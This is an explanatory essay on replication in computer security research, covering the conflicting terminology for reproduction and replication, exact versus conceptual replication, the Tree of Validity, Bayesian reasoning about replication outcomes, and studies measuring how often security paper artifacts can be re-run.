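# Replication studies in computer security: exact and conceptual replication, and why they are rare

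## What replication means in computer security

A replication study tests a published finding again to see whether it holds. In computer security, the finding might be that an attack leaks secrets from a processor, that a defence stops the attack, that one bug-finding tool beats another, or that office workers ignore a certain warning. Replications in the field are rare, even though vendors and network operators act on such findings and later papers build on them. Researchers disagree about what "reproduce" and "replicate" mean. Some papers swap the meanings that others give the two words, and one large publisher has swapped its own definitions.

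### One phishing experiment and three ways to check it

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a bad link or typing a password into a fake page. Many employers send their staff mock phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who falls for one. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomized trial of this practice, with ten mock campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization. The trial found no statistically significant link between recently completing the yearly security course and falling for the emails. The lessons after a failed test also had little effect, with an average improvement of 1.7%, according to Slashdot's summary of the trial.

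Another team that doubts this could ask for the records of who clicked on what and the original analysis scripts, then recompute the figures without sending any new emails. If the figures match, the team knows that they follow from those clicks and scripts, but it has learned nothing about any other hospital.

A replication could also send the same ten emails on the same schedule to the staff of a different hospital, again randomly assigning people to groups that see different lessons. This would collect new data on clicks using the same design.

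A replication can also keep the claim and change the test. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) tabulates earlier phishing studies, including one by Jensen and colleagues (2017) that illustrates what a different test might look like. Some participants received rule-based training, some received mindfulness training, and a control group received none. Ten days later, a mock phishing email asked for their university passwords. The mindfulness group fell for it less often than either of the other groups.

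The mindfulness result may not contradict the hospital trial, because the lesson and the people were different. It counts against the claim that training does not work, but has little bearing on the claim that the training hospitals now use does little. Before testing a claim in another way, a team has to decide exactly what the claim is.

Recomputing the figures is a reproduction. Repeating the study at the second hospital is an exact replication, because it stays as close as possible to the original design. If the team deliberately changes the test, the study is a conceptual replication.

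### How the words came to conflict

The trouble with the terms began with a practical problem at a Stanford laboratory in the mid-1980s. Schwab and colleagues recall that researchers there usually could not redo their own computations a few months after finishing a project "without considerable agony". The head of the laboratory, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, decided to distribute the programs along with the text. In his CD-ROM textbook, according to the Stanford University News Service, a reader could push a button beside an illustration to rebuild it from the original software. In 1992 Claerbout and his student Martin Karrenbach defined this kind of reproducibility for geophysicists as, in effect, running the same software on the same input and getting the same result. They said that judging it needed no expert, since "a clerk can do it" (quoted in Plesser, *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*,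 2018).

Unlike Claerbout, the biostatistician Roger Peng was concerned with what happens when somebody collects new data. In *Reproducible Research in Computational Science*, Peng (2011) called replication by independent investigators the ultimate standard for a scientific claim, and reproducibility an attainable minimum when replication costs too much. His example was the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, an enormous map of the sky that few could afford to make again. Other astronomers can at least reanalyse the data with the same code.

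Some authors then began to use the words the other way round. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the first direct swap to a 2009 machine-learning workshop paper by Drummond, whose only justification was "I think it reasonable". The swap reached computing at large in 2016 through the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose proceedings include many security papers. The ACM had started to print badges on papers whose results somebody had checked. Communications of the ACM announced that "Results Replicated" meant the checkers had used the authors' own artifacts, and "Results Reproduced" meant they had worked completely independently.

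The ACM's definitions drew on the international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, and Plesser points out that chemists had long used "reproducibility" for agreement between different laboratories with different staff and glassware. Barba replies that the metrology vocabulary has no entry for "replicability" and that measuring a physical quantity is only distantly analogous to conducting a whole scientific study. Either way, the ACM's usage conflicted with that of economics, clinical research and the social sciences, where replication means collecting new data.

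ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the society's publications board voted to swap its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization, a standards body. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 follow the old definitions, and later badges follow the new ones. The ACM did not change the badges on older papers, so "Results Replicated" on a 2018 paper means that somebody re-ran the authors' artifacts, while on a 2021 paper it means that somebody got the result without them.

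At the request of Congress, the US National Academies tried to settle the definitions of reproducibility and replicability for all of science. Their report, *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), starts from four questions about a result: whether others can check the data and analysis, whether the data and analysis support the result, whether the result turns up again in the same study context, and whether it turns up in a broader set of contexts. The committee treated the first two as questions of reproducibility, which uses the original data and code, and the last two as questions of replicability, which requires a study to obtain its own data.

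| Usage | Re-running the authors' code and data | A new study of the same claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claerbout, 1992 | reproducibility | no separate term |
| Peng, 2011 | reproducibility | replication |
| ACM badges to 14 May 2020 | replicated | reproduced |
| ACM badges since then | reproduced | replicated |
| National Academies, 2019 | reproducibility | replicability |

The bottom two rows differ on cases that are common in security, although they look identical. Bollinger and colleagues built a tool that visits websites and flags cookies likely to break European privacy law. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the field's name for a survey that puts earlier work in order), Olszewski, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran that tool again on the live web in January 2025. By the ACM's test, this leans towards reproduction because they used the original code, but by the National Academies'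 test it is replication because the data were new. Neither set of definitions has an obvious place for a study that runs newly written code on the original dataset.

From here on, *reproduction* means getting the original result again from the original code and data. *Replication* means testing the same claim again with at least some new data, code, participants or systems. Both awkward cases are therefore replications.

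The confusion persists. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey centred on high-performance computing, finds that people who work on the subject are moving towards the ACM's newer definitions. But *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* defines reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of replication studies, which is close to what the ACM now means by "replicated". Readers therefore have to check each paper's definitions before comparing its numbers with those of other papers.

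The adjectives are also ambiguous. *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* compares "replicable" with "fragile" because a result can be replicable without anyone having replicated it, just as a vase can be fragile without ever breaking. Olszewski and colleagues find that some authors use "reproducible" for papers that somebody has re-run, and others for papers that somebody could re-run.

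### Artifact, benchmark, oracle and threat model

An *artifact* is the code, data and instructions released with a paper. For instance, the cookie study's artifact includes the program that collects cookies and the processed data for training the classifier. The ACM's definition, which Beyer and Winter (2025) quote in a tutorial, is a little wider and covers any digital object that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated, whether or not it was released.

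A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, a benchmark for fuzzers (tools that feed a program malformed input until it misbehaves) could consist of a hundred programs with known bugs, with one point for each bug a fuzzer finds within a day.

The scoring rule relies on an *oracle*, the test that determines whether an output counts as correct or secure. If a fuzzer's oracle is whether the program crashes, a bug that gives an attacker the wrong file without causing a crash is not counted.

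A *threat model* is a study's set of assumptions about what the attacker and the defender know and can do. The Spectre attack exploits a processor's predictions about which instructions come next. One version assumes that the attacker can already run code on the victim's processor, as a customer of a shared cloud server can.

Most sciences have no counterpart to the threat model, and it complicates replication. Olszewski and colleagues warn that a replication can fail because the new team assumed a different adversary, even if the original work had no flaw. They discuss a defence by Jia and colleagues that plants watermarks in a machine-learning model so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy. A thief who knows about the watermark can remove it by training the stolen copy further on similar data, while one who doesn't know will leave it in place. Two teams that tested the defence against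 these different thieves could report opposite results without either making a mistake. A reproduction must keep the original threat model, but a replication may change it if the team states the change.

### Why one positive result is weak evidence

Chance alone can do a lot of damage. Imagine that researchers test 100 ideas for defences, of which 10 truly work. Their experiment detects a working defence 80% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5% of the time, both conventional figures. On average 8 working defences pass, and so do 4.5 of the 90 useless ones:

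4.5 / (8 + 4.5) = 36%

More than a third of the positive results are false, even though nobody cheated or made a mistake. If every defence that passed is tested again with fresh data, about 6.4 working defences and 0.2 useless ones pass, and the false share drops to roughly 3%. These proportions are invented, and a field whose hunches were more often right would start with a smaller false share, but a second independent test would help for the same reason.

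A second test helps because its errors are independent of those in the first. But the National Academies observe that if checkers run the same code and nobody notices a mistake in it, they may get the same wrong answer. *Reproducible research*, an online guide, describes a case from outside security in which scientists apologised for several papers whose results "had the wrong hand", meaning they were mirror images of the correct ones. Re-running the faulty program, which the scientists had inherited from a neighbouring laboratory, would have produced the same wrong results and seemed to confirm the papers.

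An unusual sample is another danger, even when it is large. The phishing trial had more than 19,500 participants, so a fluke of random assignment is less of a worry, but they all worked for one healthcare organization. Nurses reading email between patients may well behave differently from staff at a bank.

Researchers also make choices that they never report. The National Academies note that the many decisions researchers make about data selection and parameter settings can change the result. In a phishing study, for example, they must decide whether a click counts as a failure or only a typed password does, and whether to count people who never opened the email. An author who tries five such definitions and reports the one with the clearest effect has run five tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, useless training would appear to work in at least one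 of them 23% of the time. Real definitions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the reported definition cannot tell that others were tried.

Olszewski and colleagues describe a scheme from software engineering, by Gomez and colleagues, that matches each kind of change to a study with the doubt it addresses. A fresh sample from the same population tests whether the result was due to chance. A changed procedure shows whether it came from a faulty instrument. A new population tests how far the finding extends, and using new experimenters tests whether it depended on the original ones. According to the National Academies, a successful replication does not prove the original result correct, and a single failure does not refute it.

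Attack papers are a partial exception. *An untapped resource to reproduce studies*, a 2018 post by security researchers on the blog Bentham's Gaze, treats them as case studies, often interesting because they are unique. That seems right when the claim is only that a particular system can be broken into, since one genuine break-in proves it. But most attack papers also report how often the attack works or suggest that it works on other machines, and those claims are as likely as any others to be wrong because of chance or an unusual sample.

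### Reproducible without being replicable, and the reverse

Olszewski and colleagues argue that reproduction and replication control for different things, and that a paper can have either property without the other. They reject the view that reproduction is a lower standard than replication, and that a paper that fails the first is therefore unlikely to pass the second.

Anyone who downloads a public dataset and runs the original code can reproduce a result that arose by chance, but the effect disappears when researchers collect new data. As Peng pointed out in 2011, being able to reproduce an analysis does not guarantee that its results are correct.

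When researchers cannot or should not release what they used, others may still be able to test the findings without repeating the study exactly. The Spectre paper printed one proof-of-concept program, for one family of processors, and its authors did not release the rest of their experiments, so nobody can re-run the full study as published. A competent team can still build the attack from the description, run it on other hardware and measure how often it recovers the secret correctly. Olszewski and colleagues also cite a study by Reaves and colleagues, who collected over 400,000 text messages from public online gateways over 14 months. Publishing the messages could expose people's phone numbers and login codes. Without them, an outsider cannot recompute the original figures but could collect new messages from such gateways and see whether the same weaknesses appear.

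## Choosing between an exact and a conceptual replication

A team replicating the hospital phishing trial has to decide how much of it to keep. An exact replication keeps the design, while a conceptual one deliberately changes the test. The two protect against different mistakes, and most replications fall somewhere between them.

### What each type can rule out

Gomez and colleagues (2014) match each kind of change in a replication to a doubt it addresses. Olszewski and colleagues note that this scheme comes mainly from a list of the purposes of replication by the psychologist Stefan Schmidt (2009). Exact and conceptual replications do not serve all of these purposes equally well.

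The simplest purpose of a replication is to rule out chance. The team runs the same experiment on another sample of the same population, which Gomez and colleagues call a literal replication. Exact replication is most useful for this purpose, and it also gives a better estimate of the effect's size. The hospital trial found an average benefit of 1.7% from its lessons, and a second trial of the same lessons would show whether that number was typical.

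Measurement artefacts, which are differences caused by the method of measurement rather than the thing measured, are harder to catch. Suppose a hospital runs a trial of phishing training, but its mail filter opens every link to scan for malware and the trial software records each visit as a click by the employee. Trained and untrained staff would appear to fall for the emails equally often, so the training would look useless even if it worked. A second trial with the same filter and software would give the same result. Researchers would have to measure differently to find the mistake, perhaps by counting typed passwords.

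A result may also depend on who ran the study. Schmidt describes a change of experimenter as a control for fraud, but it also controls for habits that the original team never wrote down. Either an exact or a conceptual replication can provide this check, but only if outsiders carry it out.

To find out which people a result applies to, a team keeps the design and changes the participants. *Glanceable Data Visualizations for Older Adults* (While, Blascheck and colleagues, 2024) did this with an experiment from outside security, on how quickly people can read small charts on a smartwatch. The original participants were aged 19 to 64, and the 24 new ones were 65 or older. The older group needed more time in all nine combinations of chart type and amount of data. But people aged 65 to 74 differed little from the younger participants in eight of the nine, so most of the gap came from those aged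 75 and over. Each of the two older age bands had only 12 people, so 75 is a rough boundary.

In their study, While and colleagues tried to change only the participants' age, but they called it a conceptual replication. Gomez and colleagues reserve that term for a study that changes every part of the experiment to test the hypothesis itself.

### The Tree of Validity

Two labels cannot describe all these combinations, so Olszewski and colleagues draw each replication as a path through a diagram, the Tree of Validity. The root is the problem, or scientific question, which stays the same. Four layers lie below it. The domain is the study's environment, including its participants, hardware, software, and when it takes place. The method is how the researchers gather or manipulate data, the data are their observations, and the analysis turns those observations into a measure. In a study of malicious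 network traffic, for instance, the domain might be one university's network, the method a machine-learning detector, the data a record of connections, and the analysis a count of false alarms.

At each of the four layers, the new study either keeps the original part or changes it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. A study that keeps all four parts is a reproduction. The other 15 combinations range from a new analysis of the old data to a study that shares only its question with the original.

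Missing artifacts rule out some of these paths. If the authors never released their program, the eight paths that use the original method are unavailable, including the one for reproduction. If the data are private too, only four paths remain. Paths can also become unavailable over time, as in the cookie study, whose websites had changed by 2025. Olszewski and colleagues encourage authors to print a one-row summary, which they call a Seed of Validity, showing which parts of the study are available to others.

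Researchers can split, reorder or remove the layers to suit their field. In machine learning it often makes sense to separate training data from test data. Olszewski and colleagues illustrate this with work by Layton and colleagues (2024) on programs that detect fake speech. Layton and colleagues re-ran one detector, RawNet2, without changes. In another experiment they added more genuine speech to the training data, and in a third they tested the detectors only on genuine speech, which showed a bias towards calling recordings fake. Under a scheme with only two terms, both changed experiments would be called replications. The tree puts them on different branches because one changed the training data and the other changed the test data.

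Security researchers can also add the threat model, with one layer for the attacker and another for the defender. This raises the number of paths from 16 to 64, but it prevents a common confusion. For example, the original Spectre paper, by Kocher and colleagues, contains several attacks on the processor's predictions. One runs in a web page's JavaScript. It makes the processor guess wrongly at a yes-or-no branch in the program, and so reads memory outside the sandbox meant to confine the page's code. Another runs as an ordinary program on the same machine as its victim. It trains the processor to mispredict where the victim's program will jump, and breaks the isolation between the two programs.

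Olszewski and colleagues draw a separate path through their tree for each Spectre attack, because the attacker's capabilities and goal differ. A report that "Spectre works" on a new processor is therefore incomplete unless it specifies those capabilities and that goal. The attack infers secrets from small differences in timing and sometimes gets them wrong, so a replicator who changes only the processor can measure how the error rate varies between chips. She could instead change a different layer of the tree by keeping the processor and installing a proposed defence. A failed attack would then mean something different, because it would be evidence for the defence but not against the Spectre paper.

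The tree has limits, some of which its inventors concede. Two researchers may divide the same study into different layers, and the tree has no rule for deciding whether a replication succeeded. Each fork has only two branches, so a tiny change is classified the same way as a complete redesign.

### Eight types for user studies

Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, adapted the tree to research on people. Because the way researchers ask questions in a user study largely determines the data they get, Mack et al. merged method and data into one layer, which left three layers and eight types.

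They explain the types with an invented study of "Phishly", a video that teaches people to recognise phishing. In the study, British students take an online survey in 2022. They judge screenshots of emails, watch the video, and then judge screenshots again. The researchers compare the scores before and after the video with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, a standard statistical test.

| Type | Domain | Method | Analysis | What the new team does |
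|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same | same | same | repeats the survey with similar students |
| 2 | same | same | different | uses another statistical test, perhaps because the data break the first test's assumptions |
| 3 | same | different | same | moves the study from an online survey to a laboratory |
| 4 | same | different | different | moves to a laboratory and uses another test |
| 5 | different | same | same | recruits students in Switzerland |
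| 6 | different | same | different | recruits in Switzerland and uses another test |
| 7 | different | different | same | recruits in Switzerland and moves to a laboratory |
| 8 | different | different | different | changes all three |

Mack and colleagues call types 1 and 2 exact and the other six conceptual. They counted any change, however small, so one team's method was "different" because it had replaced a five-point answer scale with a seven-point one. None of the 24 published replications they examined was exact.

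By the same rule, repeating the hospital phishing trial at a second hospital would probably be a conceptual replication, which seems too strict for most purposes because no two studies share every detail. A more useful test is whether the new participants belong to the population that the claim is about. If the claim is about healthcare workers, repeating the trial at a second hospital is an exact replication because it samples the same population, while repeating it at a bank would be a conceptual one.

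Some changes are hard to avoid, even for a team attempting an exact replication. Mack and colleagues mention translation, and data protection rules that require researchers to make some questions optional. The Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS), where nearly half of the 24 replications appeared, tells authors not to reuse outdated methods just because the original study used them. A replicator who follows this advice moves away from an exact replication, perhaps for good reason, and should list every change. Mack and colleagues found such lists in some papers but struggled to work out what had changed in others.

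Each of the eight types keeps the original question, and whether a study does so depends on how that question is worded. Mack and colleagues would accept a study of whether Phishly helps elderly people or people under time pressure as a replication. They would not accept a study of an anti-phishing game, because its result, good or bad, would not test the claim about the video. If the original authors had claimed that short interactive lessons help people in general, the game might have been a fair test. The mindfulness training that Jensen and colleagues tested raises the same problem for the hospital trial.

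### A chain of password studies

A series of experiments on programmers, spanning several years, illustrates these choices. In a 2017 study by Naiakshina and colleagues, computer science students had to write code that stores users' passwords. A careless programmer might store them as plain text, so that anyone who steals the database can read them. An obvious doubt about the study is whether its results apply to professional programmers.

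In 2019 Naiakshina and colleagues repeated the student password-storage study with freelance programmers, and in 2020 with developers employed by German companies. Mack and colleagues class both as type 7, with a different domain and a different method. The freelancer study changed the method by adding deception. This may make behaviour more natural, since people may take more care when they know researchers are watching. But the participants had changed too, so if freelancers and students had stored passwords differently, the comparison alone could not have shown whether experience or deception was responsible.

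Danilova and colleagues (2020) addressed this by repeating the freelancer study without the deception. They kept the domain and the analysis, so theirs is a type 3 replication, and a difference between the two freelancer studies would point to the deception or to chance. Series of replications like this are hard to follow even for specialists. Mack and colleagues write in one passage that the 2019 study added deception and in another that it removed it. The first account fits better, since Danilova and colleagues could only remove the deception if the 2019 study had used it.

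The chain covers three populations and both ways of presenting the task. It does much less to show that the findings don't depend on who runs the experiment, because every replication shares at least one author with the study it replicates. If an outside team repeated the freelancer study exactly, it would provide an independent check that the four studies lack, even though its paper might look the least original.

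### The dispute over their value

Psychologists have argued for years over which type deserves more effort. Pashler and Harris (2012), in *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?*, disagreed with those who were not worried about the scarcity of exact replications because conceptual ones were common and seemed to be an even better test. When a conceptual replication fails, researchers can blame the new test, keep believing the claim and never publish the result, whereas they publish a success as support. A false claim can collect an impressive set of confirmations this way.

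Crandall and Sherman (2016) reply in *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress* that people explain away failed exact replications too. Psychologists have defended studies of priming, the influence of subtle cues on behaviour, by pointing to small differences between the original experiment and the failed replication, and a motivated person can always find such a difference.

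Their main argument is that exact and conceptual replications test different things. Every experiment tests both an idea and a particular way of putting it into practice, so repeating it exactly can only increase confidence in that combination. They give the example of Ole Rømer, who argued in the 1670s that light travels at a finite speed. His evidence was that the eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons came earlier when Jupiter was closer to the Earth. He repeated the observation for years, but leading astronomers still offered other explanations. They accepted the idea only after James Bradley, in 1729, got a very similar speed from apparent shifts in the positions of stars.

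Crandall and Sherman also describe how exact repetition can keep a field from noticing a mistake. A 1961 thesis by James Stoner found that people make riskier choices after discussing them in a group. For about a decade, dozens of psychologists studied this "risky shift", many using Stoner's materials, which happened to favour risk. Then Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) used different materials and showed that discussion makes groups more extreme in whichever direction they already lean. In security, a popular benchmark could mislead a whole field in the same way.

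However, Crandall and Sherman concede that a failed conceptual replication is more ambiguous than a failed exact one, and they recommend that researchers test new measures in a pilot study and check that the treatment had its intended immediate effect. They also concede that exact replication is essential where the particular procedure may become policy, as it may in a lot of security research. A hospital buys a specific course and a vendor ships a specific patch, and both need to know whether that product works, not just whether the general idea is sound.

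In *Why Replication Is Overrated*, the philosopher Uljana Feest (2019) is sceptical of both exact and conceptual replication. She uses the example of the "Mozart effect", the supposed improvement in reasoning after listening to Mozart. The original experimenters played their subjects a sonata for two pianos and then tested their spatial reasoning. If scores rise again in an exact repetition, the first rise was probably not a fluke. But the cause might be Mozart, the major key, the fast tempo or a good mood, and no number of exact repetitions can show which.

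According to Feest, conceptual replication doesn't solve the problem either. To replicate the Mozart effect with another piece of music, an experimenter has to assume that both pieces have the feature that matters, and nobody knows yet what that feature is. If the second experiment doesn't find the effect, the effect may not be real or the new piece may lack the feature. Feest would rather have researchers look directly for hidden errors of this kind, and prefers to call that work exploration.

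This is a fair warning, but conceptual replication isn't circular, because the experiment also tests the guess about which feature matters. An experimenter can guess that tempo produces the effect, announce before the experiment that another fast piece should do the same, and turn out to be wrong. Exploration also depends on replication, since nobody can study which feature of a sonata raises scores unless the sonata reliably raises them.

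How much Feest's warning matters in security depends on the claim. Everyone can agree on what it means for a program to read a secret from another program's memory, but what counts as "security awareness" is much less clear. A phishing lesson might work because people learned its rules or because it reminded them that their employer was watching, and a replication with a different lesson might keep only one of these causes.

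Another philosopher, Edouard Machery (2020), would abandon the distinction between exact and conceptual replication. He points out that an experiment samples treatments, measurements and settings as well as participants. For example, a test of whether people can spot phishing emails uses a few dozen emails to represent thousands. In Machery's view, a study is a replication if it draws new samples from the same populations, and an extension if it draws from a different population or changes something that the original study held fixed. Replications show whether an experiment gives reliable results, while extensions help to show whether the experiment supports its conclusion and how widely the finding applies.

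Machery is right that a new set of emails can be as important as a new set of people, but his proposal is weakened by the fact that researchers seldom define their populations precisely. Nobody has a list of all phishing emails, and next year's will be different. Applied strictly, his rule would turn almost every repetition into an extension. It seems better to treat exact and conceptual as the ends of a scale. A team can move toward the conceptual end by drawing new examples of the same kind, then by measuring the same thing in another way, and finally by testing the underlying idea with a different treatment. The further it moves, the more it has to argue that it is still testing the original claim.

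### What happened in software engineering

Software engineers have a little data on a similar argument, which Mäntylä, Lassenius and Vanhanen describe in *Rethinking Replication in Software Engineering*. Shull and colleagues favour exact replication because it takes fewer resources, and because two studies with different procedures are hard to compare when their results disagree. They accept that a conceptual replication is stronger evidence when the results agree. Kitchenham answers that exact replications risk repeating the flaws of the original design.

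Sjøberg and colleagues surveyed experiments published between 1993 and 2002 and found 20 replications. Five were "close" replications, which followed the original experiment as closely as possible, and all five confirmed the original results. The other 15 were "differentiated" replications, which deliberately varied the experiment, and six of them reported different results.

The five close replications may all have agreed with the original studies because they repeated the same errors. The same pattern could appear if all 20 original findings were correct but some held only under certain conditions. It could also be due to chance, since if the six disagreements had fallen at random among the 20 replications, there would be about a 13% probability that none fell among the five close ones. Mäntylä and colleagues also note that the original authors ran 11 of the 20 replications themselves,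 which may have made agreement more likely. The count is therefore consistent with the theory that close replications repeat errors, but it doesn't show how often a close replication hides a mistake.

### How much a result should change belief

Earp and Trafimow (2015) ask in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* how a failed replication should affect belief in the original research. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives an answer once someone has estimated how likely each outcome of the replication would be if the original claim were true and if it were false.

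Suppose, using invented numbers, that a published claim about a defence has a 50% chance of being true. An exact replication succeeds 90% of the time if the claim is true, but still succeeds 50% of the time if it is false, because it may repeat the error that produced the original result. A conceptual replication shares few errors with the original study, so it confirms a false claim only 5% of the time. But its designers may fail to build a test that captures the claim. If they have a 60% chance of building a suitable test, and that test succeeds 90% of the time when the claim is true, the conceptual replication confirms a true claim 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9).

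After a successful exact replication, the probability that the claim is true is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64

The same formula gives the other three results.

| | Exact replication | Conceptual replication |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the claim is true | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Chance of success if the claim is false | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Belief after a success | 0.64 | 0.92 |
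| Belief after a failure | 0.17 | 0.33 |

A successful replication is much more persuasive if it is conceptual, while a failed one is more damaging if it is exact. Both sides of the psychologists' dispute are therefore partly right, because Crandall and Sherman are thinking mostly of successes, and Pashler and Harris of failures.

The conceptual replication is also riskier. Before the work starts, its probability of success is about 0.30, compared with 0.70 for the exact one. The published record becomes misleading if unsuccessful teams don't report their results. If ten teams independently try conceptual replications of a false claim, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reader who knows about one success but not the nine failures would wrongly raise the probability of the claim to 0.92.

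The finding that a successful exact replication is weak evidence depends more on the invented numbers than the other results do. It assumes that shared errors let a false claim pass half the time. If earlier checks had reduced that to 5%, a successful exact replication would raise belief to about 0.95 and a failure would lower it to about 0.10. The exact replication would then be more informative than the conceptual one whatever the outcome. With the other numbers unchanged, this is true whenever a false claim has less than about an 8% chance of passing the exact test. Teams therefore have good reason to copy the study when they trust the original instruments and to avoid copying it when they suspect them.

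### A rule for choosing

Before choosing, a replicator should write down the claim and the most likely reason it would be wrong. If that reason is chance, or if someone is about to buy, ship or mandate what the original study tested, an exact replication is the better choice, preferably by people who had no part in the original. If the measurement is suspect, the team should use a different one on the same population. If the doubt is whether the finding holds elsewhere, the team should keep the measurement and change the population or the system. When a surprising result has never been repeated and there is no specific reason to doubt it, an exact replication should come first, because its failure is harder to blame on a new design.

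Changing one layer at a time is usually best, as when Danilova and colleagues removed the deception. Redesigning the whole study makes sense once the original result has survived an exact replication and people want to know whether the general idea is right. In every case, the team should state before collecting data which result would count against the claim. Otherwise it will be tempted to dismiss an unwelcome failure as an unfair test.

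A team with enough participants can run an exact and a conceptual replication together. Busse and colleagues (2019), replicating a survey of the security habits of experts and non-experts, saw problems with some of the original questions. Mack and colleagues report that Busse's team gave one group the original wording and another group a corrected version. If the original version in such a design gives the old result and the changed version does not, the team has shown that it can produce the finding. Critics then cannot easily blame the changed version's failure on incompetence and would have to look at what the change did.

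## Re-running the original code and data

A replicator who has chosen a design should usually start with a reproduction, if the original authors released their code and data. Suppose a team rebuilds a malware detector from a paper's description and gets 80% accuracy instead of the reported 95%. The paper might be wrong, or the team might have built the detector badly. If the team has already run the original program and got 95%, it can compare the two programs to look for the cause of the gap.

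### How often it works

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, tried to re-run machine-learning papers published from 2013 to 2022 at four leading conferences: USENIX Security, NDSS (the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium), CCS (the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security) and IEEE S&P (the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy). They found code for 298 of the 744 papers they collected, or 40%. For each of these, they followed the instructions, spent up to an hour fixing problems and let any training run for up to ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

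Of the 298 artifacts, 56% did not run, 20% ran and matched the paper, and 4% ran but gave different results. Most of the rest lacked data, settings or usable output. So only about 8% of the 744 papers had code that gave the published results. (The paper has two inconsistencies too small to matter: it gives the share that ran as both 44% and 42%, and its counts for the four conferences add up to 302 artifacts.) The figures describe a quick attempt, since someone who cared about one particular paper would spend more than an hour on it.

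They also cover a period when few of these conferences checked artifacts. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, later examined 2,009 papers on all subjects, published between 2013 and 2023 at four other security conferences. They found artifacts for 579 papers and got 35% of the artifacts to run. The share of papers with code rose from 3.3% in 2013 to 50.2% in 2023, and the share whose code ran rose from 0.8% to 21.0%. The second share may have risen partly because newer code had had less time to break.

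### Finding the artifact

The link to a paper's artifact is usually in a footnote or the reference list, but the 2023 team found one artifact only through a Twitter thread. About 1% of the papers in that study linked to an empty repository or promised code that had not appeared, in some cases years later. The 2025 study found 56 broken links, more than half to repositories from the previous four years.

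Links to recent artifacts are more reliable. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) tried to download 1,916 artifacts from papers published at the four leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and only 24 downloads failed. But 504 of the downloaded artifacts contained no source code, only material such as datasets, documents and websites. Authors sometimes keep editing a repository after publication, so a replicator should record which version she downloaded.

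### Rebuilding the environment

Research code relies on libraries that other people maintain and change. Such changes were the most common problem Olszewski and colleagues met in their 2023 study. Some repositories from as late as 2022 needed version 1 of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The standard installer no longer offered that version, so the team had to build it from source.

A newer library that works with the program but behaves slightly differently is worse than a failed installation, because instead of an error message the replicator may see only a slightly different number at the end. Authors can prevent this by listing the exact version of every library, or by packaging the program and its libraries together in a container with a tool such as Docker. But Olszewski and colleagues found several containers whose build instructions no longer worked. A finished container image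 lasts longer than its build instructions, because rebuilding it usually means downloading the libraries again.

About 11% of the artifacts in the 2025 study needed hardware or a software licence that the team did not have. One repository in the 2023 study had excellent instructions but no data, and collecting the data required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

### Running it without getting hurt

Only 28% of the artifacts in the 2023 study worked straight away. Others called functions that did not exist, or looked for files in a folder on the author's computer. One had more than 70 files and no instructions, and its authors had disabled every line of the main program. In the 2025 study, nearly half of the repositories with complete instructions ran, compared with 20% of those with an empty instruction file. Careful authors probably write better code as well as better instructions, so the instructions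 may not explain the whole difference.

Running someone else's code is also a security risk. One artifact in the 2025 study turned off address space layout randomization, which makes attacks harder by randomizing where programs are placed in memory. The artifact never turned it back on, and the instructions did not mention the change.

To see how common such dangers are, Rani and Rossow scanned 1,388 artifacts with two tools, one for risky patterns in code and one for libraries with known flaws. The tools produced 132,431 warnings, and the researchers examined 250 of them, five from each of the 50 most widespread types. They judged 138 to be false alarms. Another 102 pointed to unsafe habits, but the researchers could not show that an outsider could exploit them in normal use. The remaining 10 were plausible risks if somebody reused the code. Because the sample covers only the most widespread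 types of warning, its proportions cannot be applied to all 132,431.

One of the ten involved a program that checks whether a system has a stated property. The program saves its work in Python's "pickle" format, and loading a pickle file can run any code it contains. The program loads the saved file before checking that it is the right one. Research groups often share benchmark files for such programs, so an attacker could publish a benchmark file with a malicious pickle file beside it and take over the computer of anyone who ran the program on that benchmark.

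A sensible replicator therefore runs artifacts on a virtual machine that holds no passwords or keys, and deletes the machine afterwards. A container gives weaker protection because it shares the core of the operating system with its host computer.

### Comparing each table and figure

Code can run without errors and still not produce the results reported in the paper. In the 2023 study, the output corresponded to the paper's claims in only 43% of the repositories. One paper claimed that its system was faster, but its code printed only "DONE!". Other artifacts only demonstrated the system on a small example, or reported a different score from the one in the paper.

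Another obstacle is that training a model usually involves random choices, so a retrained model rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Authors can avoid this problem by releasing the trained model and stating which data they used for training and which for testing. Only 17% of the artifacts included a trained model, and only 22% fixed the split between training and test data. Bollinger and colleagues, who built the cookie tool, released a trained model, and Olszewski and colleagues reproduced their results with less than ten minutes of work.

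Replicators can best avoid fooling themselves by listing every table, figure and important number in the paper beforehand, then noting which script produces each one and whether it matches. A single verdict on the whole paper doesn't show which results were reproduced. In the 2025 study, reproducing part of a paper's results counted as success, and some artifacts covered only part of the claims, such as two of seven statistical tests.

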